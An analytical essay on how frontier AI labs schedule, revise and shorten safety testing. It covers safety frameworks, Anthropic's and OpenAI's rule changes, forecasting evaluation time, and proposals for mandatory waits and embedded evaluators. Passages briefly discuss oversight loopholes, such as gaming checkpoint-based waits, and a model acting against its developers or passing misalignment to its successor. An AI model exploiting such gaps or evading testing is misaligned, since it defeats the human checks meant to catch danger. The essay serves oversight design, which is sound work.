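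The timing of a change is, on its own, weak evidence of why a lab made it. Relaxing a rule a week before it would have delayed a launch looks like convenience, but honest revisions also tend to come late, because staff learn most about a safeguard while they are trying to finish it. Labs have published very little of the evidence in the right-hand column, so outsiders mostly have to rely on dates, the labs' stated reasons and one insider's account.

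### Who met the Seoul deadline?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine did, or ten counting a draft from xAI. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the final week or so.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted 12 published frameworks, which leaves eight signatories without one.

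The original signatories had almost nine months, and a small team can write a short framework in much less time. Those that missed the deadline probably gave the work a low priority. Some may have signed without a firm plan, since signing brought good publicity on the day and companies faced little penalty if they later published nothing. It would help to know when each company first assigned someone to write its framework.

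xAI set itself a second deadline. Its draft promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. It published the final framework in August, so the work took about twice as long as promised. A team that had honestly misjudged the work would probably have announced a new date, and xAI doesn't seem to have done so. Perhaps it had too few safety staff to do the work on time. Three months is also the kind of round number that people choose without estimating anything.

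Google DeepMind published its framework on time but was late with a safety report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Fuller test results followed at the end of April. Google said the first version was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

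This dispute is about what counts as a release. People outside the company could already use the model, so the public needed the safety report in March, whatever Google called the launch. Google's reply would be a fair defence if a written rule from before March exempted experimental versions. But if Google first applied the exemption to this model, calling it "experimental" simply allowed Google to launch it before finishing the report.

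### What do frameworks promise about time?

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies promise, so a company could score well and do little, or the reverse.

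The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some commitments had also become weaker without clear justification. When a company doesn't publish its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has adapted a rule or weakened it.

Three of the labs have at some point said how often they would test. The next table refers to "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

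| Framework | When the lab tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements |
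| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before each major release, and during development if forecasts suggest severe risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No fixed interval for tests, but a risk report every three to six months |

None of these rules specifies how long a round of testing should last, so a lab could test every three months and spend one day on it each time. Anthropic's 2026 policy does set a time limit for external review, asking reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a risk report.

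Anthropic has both a high score and a long list of late or withdrawn promises, partly because it wrote down more things that people could check. A lab can't miss a deadline if its framework sets no dates. California law may now encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing its document that its main framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

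### Anthropic's three-month tests

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, promised a round of tests at least every three months. A year later the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. According to Anthropic (2026), the extra days let testers improve their elicitation. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

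Finishing three days late on a three-month schedule is an overrun of about 3%, compared with 30–40% in surveys of commercial software. But the same disclosure lists work that the testers left out. Some of their tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model with six times the effective compute would still be safe, although the policy called for such a buffer. If the testers had done all this work, they would have finished more than three days late.

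The best explanation for this case is an honest misjudgement followed by a sensible revision. According to the policy's change log, the three-month rule led teams to favour frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. That is a plausible lesson from a year of trying, and a lab that only wanted to look good wouldn't have disclosed the missing techniques. Anchoring is also possible, because three months is a natural length for a business plan and no public evidence shows that anyone estimated the work before setting the rule.

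The longer interval meant that a model could improve for twice as long before Anthropic had to reassess it. With more testers, Anthropic might have been able to test both thoroughly and often. It could show that six months was a better estimate by publishing how long complete rounds of testing had taken. If they took about five months, Anthropic learned from experience, but if nobody recorded the times, the new interval may have been as arbitrary as the old one.

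The same revision dropped a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation and instead required testers to match the effort Anthropic expected from people trying to misuse the model. The new rule is better because it depends on the danger instead of the size of the training run, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. It had promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models for the current one. On 31 March 2025 it dropped that promise, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. About seven weeks later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published around the launch, says evaluators had found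 the model might help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic's explanation for dropping the promise is reasonable, but the company also hadn't finished the work. In February 2026 it wrote that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what stronger models could do. It seems to have honestly expected to gain that understanding in time. A draft of the ASL-4 tests from early 2025 would show how close Anthropic came to finishing them.

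The second change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the ASL-3 requirement to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The requirement had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, but now it excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the stronger protection did little against the dangers ASL-3 addresses. Its main worry about weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen if somebody finds a way round the filters than if an employee steals the weights, and few employees could have stolen them.

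Holden Karnofsky had worked full-time on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since January 2025 and later led its rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that some people at the company thought ASL-3 should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He calls this an "unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Others there believed they were aiming for a lower standard, which he thinks they probably met.

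So some of the staff expected more security work than the company could finish by the launch, and they had never agreed on what the standard required. This is an ordinary, honest error, because people who have different jobs in mind will give different estimates. The official reason may also be true, in which case the change would have been right even with unlimited time. The most useful evidence would be the date of Anthropic's analysis of the insider threat. It would support sensible revision if the analysis came before the company knew it would run out of time, but the change would look more like an excuse if the analysis came in the second week of May.

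The same launch shows that a condition can also produce safety work on time. ASL-3 required filters that were hard for users to bypass, and Anthropic had them working when it released the model. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something very much like its policy. The filters needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the people asking for it could cite a public requirement. He concludes that such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

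### Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It kept the existing protections but turned many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

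The old commitment rested on two forecasts that proved wrong. One was that tests would show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing doesn't prove the risk is high either. Longer studies haven't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. If a trial takes six months and a lab releases a model every month, the results apply to a model that is about six releases old.

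The other forecast was that the safeguards would be ready in time. Staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against theft by well-funded states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection that quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, describes the highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

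Anthropic told Business Insider that the change to its safety commitments reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Such direct public statements that rivals affected a safety commitment are rare. These concern a condition on future models, though, not how long Anthropic tests its current ones.

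### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky also describes from the inside how a strict condition can distort the tests that trigger it. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause under its own policy. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

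The pressure he describes resembles the reward for speed in the anagram experiment. In both, a person makes an uncertain judgement and would benefit from a particular answer. The effect is probably worst when the evidence is ambiguous, because then nobody has to ignore a clear result to reach the answer they prefer.

The tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 19 days before the new policy, left a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it would conclude that a model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't do the job, mainly on the basis of staff impressions and an internal survey in which none of the 16 participants thought it could fully replace such a researcher.

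But crossing that threshold would have required little extra work. Anthropic would have needed its existing security and a written argument about how it had reduced the risk of sabotage. It had already promised a report on sabotage for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published one five days after the launch. The threshold for advanced biological weapons is a better test of Karnofsky's worry, since he names it as one that would have been extremely damaging to cross. In the system card, Anthropic admits that the evidence on this threshold was less clear than it would have liked, and concludes that the model didn't cross it.

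That conclusion may well have been correct. Anthropic could test whether the cost of a pause affects such decisions by giving the same evidence to reviewers with no stake in the launch and asking them whether the model crossed the threshold. If they said yes much more often than Anthropic's own staff, the pressure to avoid a pause would probably be the reason.

Karnofsky's account reflects badly on Anthropic's risk assessments, which makes it more believable than an ordinary company statement. But it also helps justify a change he wanted, and a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that he stood to gain financially from Anthropic's success.

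Removing the threat of a pause should make it easier for staff to report that a model is dangerous, but it also removes a reason to finish safeguards quickly. Anthropic now relies on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews will be enough to make people meet them. The company reported in April 2026 that it had met two of these goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them.

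### Did Anthropic ever expect to pause?

The argument that Anthropic knowingly overpromised comes mostly from people who felt misled. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

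Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he told critics that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that the policy had always allowed for changes. A footnote in the early versions also contained an exception for extreme cases.

One admission in his post partly supports the critics. When he helped design such policies with METR in 2023, he already thought it would be impossible to protect a model from hostile states if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought companies should agree that it was desirable and start working towards it. He also assumed that the companies knew what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't.

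This suggests that nobody had estimated the work. The designers left feasibility to the companies. The goals came from a view of what would make AI safe, and nobody calculated what a company could build by a given year. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power also lacked such an estimate. The evidence about Anthropic does not prove that it misrepresented its plans, since Karnofsky didn't work there at the time, his doubts applied only if AI advanced very quickly, and METR openly recommended that companies include an escape clause.

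Anchoring explains little here, because the promise had no date. Part of the change was a sensible response to experience, as Anthropic learned that its tests gave ambiguous results and that strict conditions put pressure on the people interpreting them. But it didn't need two and a half years to learn that rivals might keep going, since METR had discussed that problem in 2023. Karnofsky himself writes that the lack of regulation wasn't a recent discovery.

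Williams and Freund were more forgiving in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. They first reacted badly to the change, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had never thought a pause very likely. They still worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

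Anthropic later delayed training by six weeks, which shows that a lab can wait without having promised to. But the delay doesn't replace the old commitment, which let outsiders predict when Anthropic would have to wait.

### Clauses about rivals

Several frameworks let a rival's behaviour change what the lab requires of itself.

| Framework | What a rival's behaviour can change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor |
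| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic commits to delay highly capable models until they are safe enough if it is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant rivals have strong protections |

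OpenAI's clause drew criticism within a day of its publication, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets limits on its use. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such adjustment.

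Suppose three labs have filters that stop 95, 90 and 60 of every 100 attempts to misuse their models. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could weaken their filters to just above 60, so the least careful lab would effectively set the standard for everyone. The argument for such a clause is that attackers can already use the model with the weakest filter, so better filters elsewhere protect few people. This holds only if that model is about as capable as the others and as easy to get.

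The requirement to keep overall risk low should prevent the worst outcomes, but each lab judges its own contribution. If five labs each add a small risk, each can honestly call its share insignificant, even when the combined risk is significant. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

These clauses are the clearest example of how competition can legitimately shorten safety work. If a rival launches with weak safeguards and OpenAI lowers its own requirements in response, OpenAI's staff have less to build and test before the next release. The framework allows this, so it can happen without anyone misjudging or misreporting anything. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from rivals' models in its ordinary decisions, so competitors can affect those decisions even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

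Anthropic's clauses became broader and then changed direction. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy started with strict rules and let Anthropic relax them if its rivals were careless. The new one starts with looser rules and tightens them if rivals are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead. Labs know little about each other's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the conditions applies. When it can't tell, it now keeps the looser rules, whereas the old policy would have kept the strict ones.

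The condition about being clearly ahead will probably rarely apply either. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, and a lab is unlikely to have that evidence while the leading labs are only a few months apart.

### OpenAI's unfinished rules for critical models

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also contained a condition close to a promise to pause. If a model reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security the model needed. OpenAI hadn't specified these yet, but wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

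Almost 16 months later, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra might be at the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the model came out that month.

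The condition had some effect. Besides pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many projects related to Astra and hacking stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

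This wasn't a complete halt, but OpenAI may still have followed its rule. In early August it wasn't sure that Astra had reached the level, and it could have specified the necessary safeguards internally before it was sure. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it hard to tell how much the framework contributed. OpenAI said its new measures weren't a direct reaction to the attack, but acknowledged that the attack had made the work more urgent.

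Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence against that view so far, although it lasted two weeks, which he may not consider significant.

The late update most naturally reads as an honest misjudgement, because models' hacking skills improved very quickly. But 16 months is a long time to spend writing a set of rules, so OpenAI probably also treated the task as less urgent than it was. Nothing public suggests that anyone there expected in 2025 to miss the target, and because the promise included no date, they had little to base an estimate on.

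A late rewrite has the advantage that staff can use what they learned from testing an actual critical model instead of guessing what one would be like. But they also know which product the new rules will affect and what a delay would cost, which gives them a conflict of interest. Anthropic avoided that conflict because it changed its condition before it applied to any model, but nobody will find out whether the old condition would have held.

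If OpenAI published dated drafts of its rules for critical models, outsiders could see whether it began writing them in 2025 or only after Astra's test results came in.

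## What would tie time estimates to the work instead of the release date?

A lab that wants better estimates can start with its own records. In their 1977 paper on the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky recommended that forecasters look up how similar jobs turned out and adjust their estimates to match. Flyvbjerg later developed this idea into reference class forecasting, a method for public works in which the reference class is the set of similar past projects.

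### A forecast from ten past evaluations

Suppose a lab has tested ten major models. Each time, it recorded how many days the testers planned to spend on a fixed list of tests and how many days they actually took.

| Evaluation | Planned days | Actual days | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
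| 6 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 20 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 14 | 28 | 2.0 |

From smallest to largest, the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. The eighth is 1.6, so if the lab had multiplied every plan by 1.6, the testers would have had enough time in eight of the ten evaluations. If they now estimate that a new model needs 15 days, the lab should plan for

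15 × 1.6 = 24 days

A lab that accepts an even chance of running late would use the median ratio, 1.35, and plan for about 20 days. Managers can reasonably make that choice if they know the risk.

Ten evaluations are a small sample, though. If the next one resembles the others, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 gaps below, between and above the ten known ratios. The chance that 1.6 is enough is therefore 8/11, or 73%, rather than 80%. To get above 80%, the lab would need to use the ninth ratio, 2.0, and plan for 30 days.

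The next evaluation may also differ from earlier ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that pace, a record from two years ago is of little use for estimating how long the next model will take to evaluate, but a lab that uses only recent cases will have very few.

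A lab can get around this by forecasting each stage separately. A lab that has tested only ten major models has probably debugged hundreds of agent tasks and recruited for several human trials, and some of that experience carries over to a new model. External evaluators could also pool their records from several labs.

A harder problem is that teams record no overrun when they drop tests to meet a launch date. If the testers in evaluation 8 had stopped at a launch on the fifth day, their ratio would be 1.0 instead of 2.4, and a table full of such cases would make the lab's estimates look perfect. To get accurate ratios, a lab would have to finish the dropped tests after launch for at least some models, which might also reveal dangers that the shorter testing missed.

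A manager who wants a total of 15 days can manipulate the method too, by dividing 15 by 1.6 and pressing the testers for an estimate of about nine days. Or the manager can dismiss evaluations 8 and 10 as flukes, so that multiplying by 1.6 appears to allow enough time for any model. It would help if someone outside the launch team kept the records and decided which cases count.

### How has the method done in public works?

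The British government adopted a version of the method for transport projects in 2004, with Flyvbjerg's help. Under its guidance, planners who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget added 57% to the estimated cost of a railway and 32% to that of a road.

That year, reviewers applied the railway figure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including a reserve, and the reviewers estimated £400 million. Edinburgh's trams opened in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The city had changed the route by then, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the method doesn't seem to have been too pessimistic.

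Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke made a broader comparison using data from real projects in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016). Reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than the common alternatives they tried. The students who avoided the planning fallacy by connecting past assignments to the new one did something similar on a small scale.

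This is decent evidence that the method improves forecasts, but weaker evidence that it makes projects run better, because a contractor who knows the budget includes an extra 57% may spend it. Testers might likewise fill 24 days with elicitation, though the lab would at least learn more about its model from the extra work.

### Estimates made before anyone names a date

A lab can correct for optimism by multiplying its estimate by a factor drawn from past records, but an early launch date can still pull down the original estimate. Warnings help only partly, since the workshop for software developers left more than half of the anchor's effect in place. Keeping the date from the testers until they have given an estimate should work better.

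A lab could do this in four steps:

1. Someone outside the product team writes the list of tests.
2. The testers estimate how long the list will take.
3. The lab files the list and the estimate with an outsider.
4. The product team tells the testers the launch date.

The order matters because a manager who can shorten the list first doesn't need to influence the estimate.

When a company releases a model nearly every month, testers can often guess the release date anyway. They also have to estimate before they know what the model can do. The lab could let them revise the estimate as results come in, provided it keeps every version and the reasons for each change. Six days added after testers discovered an unexpected hacking ability would clearly come from the work, while someone would have to explain a six-day cut made in the week a rival announced a launch.

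Some safety researchers already recommend that labs commit in advance to how they will interpret test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for how labs report biological and chemical tests. One criterion gives a lab full credit only if it states what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. In the paper's example, a fictional company sends its criteria to the British and American government institutes before testing. The company could easily include the number of days it plans to spend on the tests.

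### Publishing how long the teams had

STREAM also covers how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before deployment. A report meets the minimum if it makes some statement about this. For full credit it must give a rough figure, such as a range of dates or a number of days. In the model answer, a company finishes its tests on 23 December and its team has from 1 to 15 January to discuss the results and make a recommendation.

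STREAM's criterion on reporting the time between results and launch would add a figure that labs seldom publish. But it doesn't cover how long the tests took or how long the testers wanted. Because STREAM grades only the reporting, a lab gets the same credit for reporting two days as for reporting two weeks. A lab could also make the interval look longer by counting from the first result on an early checkpoint.

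A more useful disclosure would give the estimate testers made before they knew the release date, the number of days they had, and the tests they dropped. Readers could then see when testers had ten days for work they had estimated would take 25, which a system card can otherwise leave out.

Labs have been slow to publish some of these details. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, against STREAM. For 16 of the 23 criteria considered, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. No report met any of the other seven. For example, no lab stated in its report what concrete results would have changed its conclusions. The reports predate STREAM, so they don't show whether the standard has changed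 labs' reporting.

The comparison also shows why readers need more than a number of days. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, used a harder version that required selecting every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't cutting corners. But a lab in a hurry could switch to an easier test, finish on time and miss the model's progress.

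### What do state laws require?

The American state laws mainly require labs to publish information. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, summarises the rules in California and New York. California requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they publicly deploy a new frontier model. The report must cover the model's catastrophic risks, its evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York will require the same from the start of 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

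None of these provisions sets a number of days for testing. A lab can meet the reporting rules in California and New York by testing for two days and saying so. Those rules may even strengthen the launch date's influence, because the report is due when the model comes out.

Audits could be more useful if auditors looked at planning records. An annual audit can't lengthen a test that ended months earlier, but an auditor could compare a year's estimates with the time testers actually got and publish the comparison. A lab could also write a minimum testing time into its safety framework. California's fines would give the lab a reason to keep that promise, but they also discourage labs from making promises that specific.

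### What should a minimum wait hold up?

A law could instead make labs wait a set number of days before release, which would remove much of the incentive to underestimate testing time. The main drawback of longer testing is usually the delay, but if a lab has to wait 28 days anyway, a 25-day test delays nothing, and nobody gains by pretending that it takes 12. The incentive remains for tests longer than 28 days.

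People have proposed or tried waits at several points, and they protect against different things.

| What has to wait | Example | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Claude Mythos Preview | Use the model internally, even to build its successor |
| Internal use beyond safety testing | annawang's proposal | Continue training the model and work with older ones |
| Use in improving later models | Amodei's 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's 14-day trial | Use the model for other work |
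| Training of the next model | Anthropic's six-week delay | Do research with the models it has |

Waiting before release gives outside testers time but doesn't protect anyone from a model that staff already use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that people inside a company could misuse a model, that the model could act against its developers' wishes, and that thieves could steal it even when it is only in storage. METR therefore wants labs to test earlier and forecast a model's abilities before training it.

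*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that waiting only before release may do harm. If a lab uses a misaligned model to build its successor, the successor may inherit the problem long before the public sees either model. A longer wait also widens the gap between what the lab has and what outsiders can study or use to defend themselves. The author accepts that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and is far from confident about whether delay is better or worse overall. The argument is strongest for models that can do much of a lab's research. A wait before release seems sensible for a model whose main danger is misuse by outsiders.

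Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, proposes a simple rule to close the gap by limiting labs to publicly released models for their own research. Brinton thinks this would cost labs little revenue. But it would give them another reason to hurry, because an early launch would both bring in customers and speed up research. Without a minimum testing time, the rule could make the problem worse.

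### A wait that starts with a filed checkpoint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. During training, the lab regularly saves checkpoints and sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. The lab may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or swarms of agents, take longer to appear.

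The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. A lab that wrongly says its model isn't covered would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

annawang considered making labs wait before training the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it. Labs would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause, so abilities might jump when training resumed.

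If the wait applies to the exact weights, the hash stops a lab from filing an early, unfinished checkpoint to start the clock and then using the final version as soon as the time is up. The early filing would only permit the lab to use the unfinished model. But annawang also mentions a looser version, in which the clock starts with any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the lab finally uses. That would let labs get around the wait again, because somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and the snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 differed considerably in biology and hacking.

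Strict matching can discourage labs from retraining a model to fix faults. If testers find a fault on the ninth day and the lab retrains the model, the new weights have a new hash and the wait starts again, so the lab may prefer to cover the fault with a filter or leave it unfixed. A shorter second wait for small repairs would help, though the rule would have to define which repairs count as small.

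A lab could also file a new checkpoint every day. With a ten-day wait, ten checkpoints would be waiting at any time, and staff could always use the one whose wait had just ended. Testers couldn't examine all ten properly. Besides counting days, the auditor should therefore check that testers completed a fixed list of tests on each checkpoint before staff use it.

### Are 14 days enough?

Amodei's proposal is narrower than annawang's. It would bar labs for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for now.

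Amodei mainly wants to slow the cycle in which AI builds better AI, and critics have judged the proposal by that aim. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

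Lifland looks at earlier milestones. In the same project's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and welcomes the practice it gives labs, but would like a longer one. Both analyses come from one family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

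elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such waits with a limit on the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable. They consider the limit about as good or slightly better, and think a combination would be best, because the limit slows research immediately and the wait has benefits that last.

These criticisms matter less for testing. A 60-day wait that hardly slows the technology still gives testers about 43 business days, more than twice the European norm of 20. METR had fourteen calendar days with Mythos 5.1, or only ten business days, and annawang's starting figure of ten calendar days contains six to eight. Both periods are too short for large human trials unless recruitment starts early.

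Any minimum may also become the standard length. Suppose five models need 8, 12, 20, 30 and 45 days of testing. If the law requires 20 days and every lab stops there, the first two models get more time than they need, and the last two are 10 and 25 days short. Those two are probably the most unusual, and so the ones where testing matters most. Labs might also crowd their decisions into the last days of the wait, as the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines. A better rule would make the lab wait until 20 days have passed and the testers have finished their list.

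### Testers who can object

None of these rules works if only the launch team knows whether the tests are finished. The law Amodei proposes would require every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would judge whether the lab's safety practices are adequate and check that staff follow them. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson. Amodei writes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

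Embedded evaluators could collect evidence that outsiders lack. They could read the launch plan, ask testers privately how long their work will take, and check whether the lab dropped a planned test after news of a rival's launch. They would also need less time to get started on each evaluation because they would already know the lab's systems.

But they would hear about the launch date every day, as employees do, which could anchor their estimates too. They might also soften their conclusions to keep their access and stay on good terms with the people around them. A lab could reduce both problems by having a second group, outside the building, estimate the time from the list of tests alone.

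Labs also have understandable reasons to limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could pass knowledge between them, even by accident. Launch dates are especially sensitive, because a lab that learns a rival's date may rush to beat it. Access to planning records would therefore need strict confidentiality, with publication only after the launch.

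Other external evaluators may keep quiet about a short deadline because the lab approves some of their reports and decides who tests its next model. A simple remedy would be to require every evaluator to complete a standard statement of how many days they asked for, how many they had and which tests they left out. Evaluators would then not look difficult for answering honestly, since all of them would have to answer. The lab could still correct a date or remove a secret, but it couldn't delete the statement.

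Evaluators could abuse this by always asking for too much time, since delays do them little harm. The records kept for reference class forecasting would help here too, because an evaluator that always asks for 40 days but rarely finds anything after day 15 would struggle to justify the request.

### One careful lab among several

A lab can adopt nearly all of these remedies on its own, but its rivals can still launch early. In the earlier example of five labs that each need 30 days but stop when they think they have done enough, the first launch comes after about 21 days on average. If one lab binds itself to 30 days, the first launch comes after about 22. If all five do, it comes after at least 30.

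The difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends may reflect this problem. The Straits Times attributes it to pressure from investors and the race between labs. Or Anthropic may be starting with a small experiment, since Amodei says the number of days could grow. Either way, the company hasn't yet adopted on its own the wait that its chief executive thinks the law should impose on everyone.

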